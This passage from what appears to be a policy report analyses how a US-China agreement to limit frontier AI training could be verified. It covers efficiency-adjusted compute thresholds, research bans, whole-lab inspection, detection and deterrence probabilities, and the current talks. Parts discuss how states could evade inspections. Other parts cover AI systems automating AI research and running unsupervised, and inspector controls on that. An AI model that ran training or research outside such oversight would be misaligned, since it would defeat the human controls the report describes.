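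The biggest difficulty may be that nobody knows how fast to lower the threshold. If efficiency improves 3x a year and governments lower the limit 16x, the limit becomes more than 5x stricter for legitimate developers every year, for no benefit. If efficiency improves 16x and governments lower the limit only 3x, the permitted runs become more powerful by the same factor. After two years, either error amounts to a factor of about 28. The published estimates are too uncertain to rule out either one, so an agreement would need its own way of measuring efficiency, perhaps from the declared training runs that its inspectors already review.

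## Limiting research and inspecting laboratories

An agreement would last longer if efficiency improved more slowly, so some proposals would restrict the research behind the improvements. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban certain kinds of research. A more recent proposal would put foreign inspectors inside the largest AI companies.

### What the draft treaty restricts

Scher and colleagues would restrict four kinds of research:

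- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or greatly reduce the compute it needs;
- ways of training across many sites or otherwise getting around the compute thresholds;
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

In the formula from the previous section, restricting training methods would lower the algorithmic gain, g, and restricting chip research would lower the hardware gain, h. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, would stay legal if it didn't advance AI in general. The draft also allows for later restrictions on alternatives to today's machine learning, such as systems modeled closely on the brain. Such alternatives might need so few chips that counting chips would no longer help.

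Under MIRI's proposal, a Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would divide restricted research into two classes. "Controlled" projects could continue if governments monitored them and let the division review them, while "banned" projects would have to stop. The division could move the boundary as the field changed, but the power to modify the agreement itself would belong to a council, initially made up of the United States and China.

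Under the draft, governments would also have to stop anyone from funding, teaching, publishing or hosting banned research. The draft covers all these activities because a company in one country could hire a researcher in a second to run experiments on chips in a third. All three governments would then be responsible.

The boundary between legal and illegal work would be hard to draw. An engineer who makes a medical model cheaper to train may have found a way to make every model cheaper to train, and may not know it until the experiment is over. The draft therefore requires secure channels for reporting and containing such accidental discoveries.

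### Checking on researchers

Each government would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in nearby fields, explain the rules to them and punish violations. Since other governments wouldn't rely on that agency alone, American and Chinese officials would also interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track their employment, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. The law would protect whistleblowers and their families, and no confidentiality agreement could stop them from reporting a violation. Scher and colleagues suggest offering them asylum and money too.

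The number of officials needed depends on whom they have to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the main hardware companies employ around a million. If one official can do 200 interviews a year, interviewing everyone once a year would take 25 officials for the technical staff, 350 for the conference attendees and 5,000 for the hardware employees.

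Interviews are much better at exposing large projects than small ones. Suppose each participant in a secret project has a 5% chance of revealing it when interviewed. Interviewing everyone would expose a project of 100 people 99% of the time, but a project of 20 only 64% of the time and one of five 23%. These figures are optimistic, because a government could coach its staff. The draft lets a researcher's home government oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. This protects the researcher from foreign officials, but anyone who wanted to report a secret program might have to do it in front of the government running it.

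Employment is easier to check, since people would notice if a hundred well-known specialists left their jobs at once. Governments could also pay researchers to do something else. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work, as a precedent. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns $350,000 a year. Paying 5,000 AI researchers that much would cost $1.75 billion a year, less than a fifth of the price of the chips needed to break Aguirre's ban in 90 days.

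In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the draft came out, Scher (2025) called verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points. He described the methods as a "kitchen sink approach" and said he wasn't sure they would work. The published draft relies on much the same methods.

### Inspectors inside the laboratories

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, proposes what it calls whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside both countries' leading AI companies. They could enter offices and data centers, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They would see about as much as a company's head of information security but couldn't change anything.

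The argument for inspecting large laboratories is that they already produce most of the evidence an inspector needs. According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes and constantly save logs of experiments to keep track of their chips. Inspectors could therefore find records of a large experiment, even though they couldn't detect the idea behind it when somebody first had it. AI Frontiers compares hiding an unapproved training run from these inspectors to taking off without being seen by air-traffic control.

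With this access, inspectors could enforce rules that can't be stated as a compute threshold. They could check whether the jobs using the most compute were research on new capabilities. They could test a model before and after post-training, block its release if it had improved too much, and read the training data to see which skills the company was trying to teach. Governments might allow training for medicine or for resistance to misuse, for example, while restricting other kinds. These checks would cover much of the post-training that a limit on large runs misses. Inspectors could also measure how quickly efficiency was improving, to help governments adjust the threshold.

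AI Frontiers calls much of this monitoring "largely trivial", which seems too confident. An inspector would need considerable expertise to tell an efficiency experiment from routine maintenance, and employees could discuss a forbidden project away from company systems. The commentary suggests that AI agents could search the records, but doesn't report a trial or estimate how many inspectors each company would need.

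Its comparison with nuclear arms control also understates how much access the inspectors would have. American and Russian inspectors could count warheads without learning how to build them. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving former production sites, and sometimes X-ray them, but couldn't enter the sites. An inspector who read an AI company's code would learn its methods. AI Frontiers replies that states can steal these secrets anyway, and Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it is entirely possible that China is already taking American companies' weights. Even so, inspections would give both governments the most efficient known methods, which either could use in a secret project.

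### Controls on how companies work

Governments could instead regulate how companies develop AI without forbidding particular research. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published by the legal site Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that development and deployment can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is a weak version of this approach. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes its four layers: controls on a model's abilities and behavior, an internal team that tests the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee. But the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't specify what the auditor must test. California's law on frontier AI also lets companies design their own safety practices, but it lets public bodies verify the companies'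 claims, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a stricter, treaty-based version. Developers above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, security and management, and a network of national safety institutes could halt development if the risks were unacceptable.

Companies would probably accept audits more readily than foreign inspectors reading their messages. However, a company could pass every audit and still discover how to train the same model with a tenth of the compute. These controls would keep a threshold effective for longer only if auditors could stop the research. A rival government would also need a reason to trust the auditors.

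### What still gets through

Inspections and research limits work best on large, known teams, which can afford the biggest experiments. But about half of the innovations in Barnett's study needed no more than eight H100s, so a small group could do useful work outside an inspected laboratory. A ban also cannot withdraw published research, so a violator would start with every method that was public when the agreement began.

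A ban on publication could still slow violators considerably, because they now benefit from discoveries made all over the world. If researchers stopped publishing, a secret team would have only its own discoveries and whatever it could steal. The ban would therefore slow even small groups that inspectors hadn't found. Koonin's argument depends on new methods continuing to become public, which an agreement could partly prevent. But outsiders would find it harder to tell how fast efficiency was improving, so governments would depend more on inspectors and on reports from controlled projects.

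Research by AI systems is a bigger problem for these limits. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* quotes OpenAI as saying that its programming tool, Codex, helped monitor and debug the training run for Codex's newest version. The essay describes the likely effect of such automation on progress as very uncertain. Scher's case for watching researchers depends on humans doing most of the work. Once AI systems do most of it, he says, inspectors will have to find out whether anyone is using a model for AI research, which looks much harder.

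If an AI model were a good enough researcher, there might be only two or three people for officials to interview. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP to write one token. At a tenth of full speed, the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues leave unmonitored could produce about 11,000 tokens a second, enough for more than 200 AI agents writing 50 tokens a second each. This calculation is rough, and a model of that size may not be a good enough researcher. Its experiments would also need chips.

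AI Frontiers proposes that inspectors in large laboratories limit how long AI agents work unsupervised, monitor how much compute a company uses to run its own models, and forbid those models to start training runs. The campaign group ARI wants companies to disclose auditable measures of human oversight and report important changes within four business days. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want governments to decide in advance when automated research becomes too dangerous, then give companies incentives to move resources to safer work. They would avoid a general ban.

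All of these measures require access to whoever is running the AI. If an open-weight model could do research competently, inspectors in a few laboratories would miss most of its users. Open models are four to eight months behind closed ones, so governments would have little time to act after a company built the first model with this ability.

### Scientific freedom, surveillance and secret programs

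Research bans restrict speech as well as experiments. American courts presume that the government can't forbid publication in advance, and make an exception only for a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule was constitutional.

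Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that their ban would restrict little research outside AI and that scientists have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily, as biologists did for certain genetic experiments at the Asilomar conference in 1975. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves", where chips that can train models would still be available. These measures would help chemists and doctors who use AI. People who study AI itself would lose much of their field, and exemptions can't do much to prevent that without also letting efficiency improve.

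Monitoring researchers could also help an authoritarian government control them. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence would be worse, since it might give one to ten people control of the most powerful technology in history. They recommend narrow powers, transparency and shared control to limit abuse. Their comparison will convince only those who already expect superintelligence. A government could also keep using its list of researchers after the danger had passed. Whole-lab inspection is easier to defend on this point, because it covers several thousand people at companies that already monitor them.

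Secret state programs are a harder problem. Scher worries that both governments might move some chips and leading scientists into hidden projects, perhaps in the year before inspections start. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, so governments would be strongly tempted to cheat. Scher replies that a superintelligence nobody can control would endanger its owner too. This should deter a government that believes it, but another government might trust its own scientists to keep control.

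AI Frontiers proposes using sales records, satellite images and electricity data to find secret programs, so whole-lab inspection still depends on an accurate count of chips. That count could expose a secret program that needed a large share of the chips, but probably not one with 20 researchers and a few hundred chips.

### What slower progress would buy

Restrictions on research would cause some delay even if they only partly worked. The table returns to the case of a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s under Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP and gives the number of years until the cluster can train the forbidden model in 90 days. If progress runs at half speed, a year's worth takes two years, so 3x a year becomes about 1.7x.

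| Efficiency gain without restrictions | Full speed | Three-quarter speed | Half speed | Quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 3.2 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 12.7 |
| 6x a year | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 16x a year | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 60x a year | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.4 |

Halving the speed of progress adds 38 months if efficiency is improving 3x a year, but only 15 months if it is improving 16x a year. Restrictions therefore add the least time when efficiency is improving fastest.

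The proposal in Mint aims for a pause of a decade or more, depending on efficiency gains. Under Aguirre's limit, the cluster would stay too small for ten years only if those gains fell to about 1.4x a year. But the Mint proposal would also stop production of chips that can train models and phase out the old ones, which should leave violators with fewer chips.

Even at half the 3x rate, one discovery as valuable as the transformer, made just after signing, would cut the 6.3 years to 2.7. If the team that made it kept it secret, other governments might not find out in time to lower the threshold.

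## How much certainty governments need and what inspections reveal

Even if inspectors used every check described so far, no government could be certain that its rival was complying. Each government would have to decide how much risk of undetected cheating to accept. A politician who calls an agreement unverifiable may mean that inspectors would miss most violations, or only that the remaining risk is too high to accept.

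### The test-ban talks of 1963

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) takes its main example from the negotiations over a nuclear test ban. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections mattered, but they also gave each side a chance to spy. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not the result of seismologists' calculations.

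The two governments also disagreed about procedures and wording, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections, so it covered only tests they could monitor from a distance. An AI agreement could do the same by limiting only training runs that need a very large data center.

Technical evidence did affect the debate. A bomb exploded in a large enough underground cavity sends out weaker seismic waves, so a cheater could in principle hide a test. How well this would work depended on the rock, the construction and what other traces the cheater left. Opponents of a complete test ban assumed conditions that favored the cheater, while supporters stressed the difficulty of hiding a test and the consequences of being caught. Daley, who draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification,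 expects the same dispute over a compute threshold. Governments would have to agree on how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to find, how reliably and how soon, and opponents could treat every imaginable evasion as proof that inspections are useless.

### Detection before breakout

Breakout time is the time a violator needs from starting to cheat to obtaining the forbidden capability. If inspectors have the same chance of finding a violation each year, then:

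chance of detection in time = 1 − (1 − chance per year)^(breakout time in years)

Under Aguirre's limit, a violator with a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would have to wait about 3.2 years for better algorithms, or 1.4 years if a discovery as valuable as the transformer came early. If, for illustration, inspectors had a 30% chance of finding the cluster each year in both cases, they would catch it in time with probability 0.68 in the slower case and 0.39 in the faster one. A violator that already has enough hidden chips, such as 320 H100s under the ban proposed by Scher and colleagues, needs only 90 days.

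| Chance of detection per year | Breakout in 90 days | Breakout in 1.4 years | Breakout in 3.2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 14% | 29% |
| 30% | 8% | 39% | 68% |
| 50% | 16% | 62% | 89% |
| 80% | 33% | 89% | 99% |

Governments also need time to confirm a finding, agree on a response and get the work stopped. If that takes six months, the 0.68 probability falls to 0.62 and the 0.39 to 0.27. According to Daley, finding a violation after somebody has trained and copied the model gives governments information but no warning. The real chance of detection would also vary over time, because building or running a data center leaves more traces than letting it sit idle.

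Combining several methods, like the six layers described earlier, raises the chance of detection, but weaknesses they share limit how much. Suppose three methods each find 40% of hidden sites. If their failures are independent, together they find 78%, and ten such methods would find more than 99%. But suppose 30% of the sites are on closed military bases where none of the methods works, while each method still finds 40% of all sites. Three methods then find only 64%, and no number of similar methods could find more than 70%. A government that wants more assurance should therefore look for a method that works where the others fail. A satellite or a spy may add more than another device that inspectors can install only with the host's permission.

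### When detection deters

A high chance of detection deters a government only if it has more to lose than to gain. Let G be what it gains by cheating successfully, L what it loses if others catch it in time, and q its estimate of the chance that they will. If it cares only about the average outcome, it will comply when

q > G ÷ (G + L).

When the gain and the loss are equal, a 50% chance of detection is enough. If the loss is three times the gain, 25% is enough, but if the gain is ten times the loss, inspectors need 91%. The 68% chance of detection in the example would deter a government whose gain was up to about twice its loss. The 39% chance would deter it only if the gain was less than about two thirds of the loss.

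Nobody can measure these quantities well. A government that expects superintelligence to give it lasting dominance will set G extremely high, while one that expects to lose control of the system may see nothing to gain. L depends on what other governments do after they find a violation. Dodge and Hochberg recall that other countries knew Germany was violating the Versailles Treaty after the First World War but lacked the political will to enforce it. L was therefore close to zero, so even perfect detection would not have deterred Germany.

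Daley wants governments to agree in advance on which breaches are serious and how to respond to them, for example with stricter inspections or by cutting off access to each other's markets. Market access is worth a lot to both the United States and China, but probably not enough to deter a government that expects to dominate the world. The response to such a government would have to stop the training run.

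### Why more access can make agreement harder

Inspectors with more access are more likely to detect violations, but they also see more secrets. Daley examines an agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare in advance every training run above a threshold. To check a declaration, inspectors might ask for chip counts, network traffic, and details of how the chips are connected and what they are running. They could also learn how quickly the country can redirect its chips in a crisis, where its bottlenecks are, which data centers serve the military, and how a leading company organizes its training.

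The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this problem explains why arms control is so rare. The problem is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognize from outside, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An inspector has to go inside to tell the difference, and may see valuable commercial processes there. This is partly why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system. A large AI data center is easy to spot, like a silo, but it has many possible uses, like a fermenter.

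Better analysis of the data could make governments more reluctant to share it. A series of reports that only confirm compliance might reveal the timing of a company's experiments to someone who also has its electricity use, job advertisements and chip deliveries. A rival could also store the reports and analyze them years later with a better AI model. Daley describes a feedback loop in which a government that fears this shares less data, its rival becomes less certain and asks for more access, and the first government becomes more fearful. He concludes that improving monitoring technology can make an agreement less likely.

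The loop is plausible, but its strength depends on the threshold, because inspections under a lower threshold expose more secrets. Under Aguirre's limit, inspectors would mainly have to account for the largest data centers, whose size outsiders already estimate from satellite images and sales figures. Under the ban proposed by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would have to know what clusters of a few hundred chips, including military ones, were being used for.

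The technical response is to separate evidence of compliance from all other information. Daley calls this "filterability" and wants the inspected side to be able to check what each device collected, kept and passed on. The network tap described earlier is meant to do this by sending out only fingerprints of the traffic. Researchers have also measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole inspection system could keep secrets from a hostile state. No such safeguard could stop an intelligence agency from combining the reports with what it learned elsewhere.

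Other proposals rely on institutions. In Daley's example, a jointly governed technical body receives narrowly defined records, compares them with chip inventories and asks for access only when something looks wrong. Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* suggests that countries without leading AI companies should help verify agreements, since they have no such company to protect and couldn't do much with stolen methods. It proposes Australia, which hosts 21 monitoring stations for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but acknowledges that Beijing is unlikely to consider an American ally neutral. Australia shares intelligence with the United States, so Chinese officials would reasonably assume that Washington saw whatever Australian inspectors saw. Beijing would be more likely to accept a team that included countries closer to China.

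The two governments could also test the methods together before negotiating a treaty. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used in the 1996 test-ban treaty. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter rounds of testing, in which both sides agree beforehand on how a violator might behave and then publish the error ranges. Opponents would then find it harder to raise the same technical doubts whenever an agreement came close.

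### What earlier inspection systems looked like

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, uses an Uppsala University database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 agreements from 1959 to 2015, whereas comparisons are usually with one or two famous treaties.

Treaties between two countries relied on the countries' own inspectors 95% of the time. Under the 1987 missile treaty, for example, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international organization 47% of the time, compared with 5% for two-country treaties. Hundreds of governments can't easily organize inspections of each other, and a neutral organization's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

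International organizations also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that report continuously, eight or nine times as often as countries inspecting each other did. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose a new AI inspectorate that would continuously monitor electricity, chip exports and the use of cloud services, and visit sites when the data looked odd. Some visits would start automatically, without any government having to make an accusation. Under past treaties, governments have tended not to demand a special inspection when the suspect had a powerful protector. The automatic trigger would need a low rate of false alarms, or inspectors would spend their time visiting innocent companies.

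The database has ten promises not to interfere with other countries' satellites and similar national technical means, and seven bans on concealment, all in treaties between two countries. An AI treaty among more countries could adopt both. If it banned concealment, burying a data center to hide it from satellites would be a violation, and inspectors wouldn't have to prove what its chips had computed.

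The database records what negotiators agreed to, which is weak evidence of what catches cheaters. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also say that AI differs from older weapons in the many civilian uses of its chips, in experts' pay and in how fast it changes. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The inspection rules for chemical weapons have stayed largely the same since 1997, but rules for AI might need revising every 6 to 24 months.

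### Would governments comply equally?

In the part of their article they wrote themselves, Dodge and Hochberg argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They expect American courts to enforce a treaty against American companies, and the Chinese Communist Party to make sure Chinese companies ignore it. They see the same pattern in Soviet arms control, and add that treaties made it harder for the United States to learn about the weapons covered.

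This is a good argument against relying on each country to police itself, but a weaker one against using foreign inspectors, satellites and chip counts to check Chinese data centers directly, since these don't depend on Chinese courts. An American government that shared these suspicions could insist on access to Chinese chip factories before signing. Chinese officials have their own suspicions, as their objections to chip tracking showed, and would want similar access in the United States, where most of the chips are.

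Dodge and Hochberg also argue that China is behind in leading models and hardware, so it would benefit if everyone else slowed down. Under a fixed limit, Chinese companies could legally catch up while American companies had to wait, and inspections could not change that. Washington would accept such a limit only if it considered the danger of further progress greater than the value of its lead. Daley similarly argues that a country expecting a lasting advantage would have little reason to join his more modest agreement on warnings.

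The number of countries adds to the risk. Koonin counts dozens that pursue frontier AI. If 30 governments each had a 2% chance of cheating successfully in a given year, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 45%. A high threshold also reduces this risk, because few of the 30 could obtain enough chips to exceed it.

### Smaller commitments

Governments may not accept the risk or the inspections that a broad limit involves, so some researchers would start with more modest cooperation. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, proposes "AI safety in parallel." Each country would make its own systems safer out of self-interest, and the two would exchange warnings and ways of testing for dangerous abilities. Some of this knowledge could also help a rival build better models, but Sheehan would still share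 a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and thinks ones with real penalties are probably impossible for now. American officials couldn't simply trust a Chinese promise, but they could often tell from a detailed conversation whether the other side had thought seriously about a risk. This approach needs no inspectors, but it leaves each country free to start any training run. Sheehan acknowledges that the approach may not be enough.

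In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers for the Safe AI Forum, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how to turn broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims" that governments can verify. They discuss three ways to verify them, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, but caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing with public authorities and companies. The pilots by Amodo and Lucid Computing test this kind of concrete claim.

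A commitment can be narrow and still be almost impossible to check, as the latest understanding between Washington and Beijing shows.

### Where the American and Chinese talks stand

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a government dialogue on AI after their summit in Beijing in May 2026. In September, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold the next exchange in November, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

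After the presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without a human involved. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had affirmed something similar about nuclear weapons. The new understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. Counting chips would not help, because an outsider can't see whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

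The two governments' public agenda covers testing methods, incident alerts and human control, but not verification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future." Trump has said that he and Xi both want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but he has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation."

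Even with more political will, the two governments would struggle to carry out an agreement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither has an institution with both the expertise to test advanced models and the authority to act on the results. In the United States, CAISI has much of the expertise but can only make recommendations. An earlier dialogue, held in Geneva in 2024, ended with the change of American administration. Asia Society blames this mainly on the dialogue's reliance on diplomats and White House staff who lacked technical capacity or authority over AI models. Asia Society expects the new process to take at least one or two years and to produce several narrow confidence-building measures, beginning with cybersecurity and the misuse of biology.
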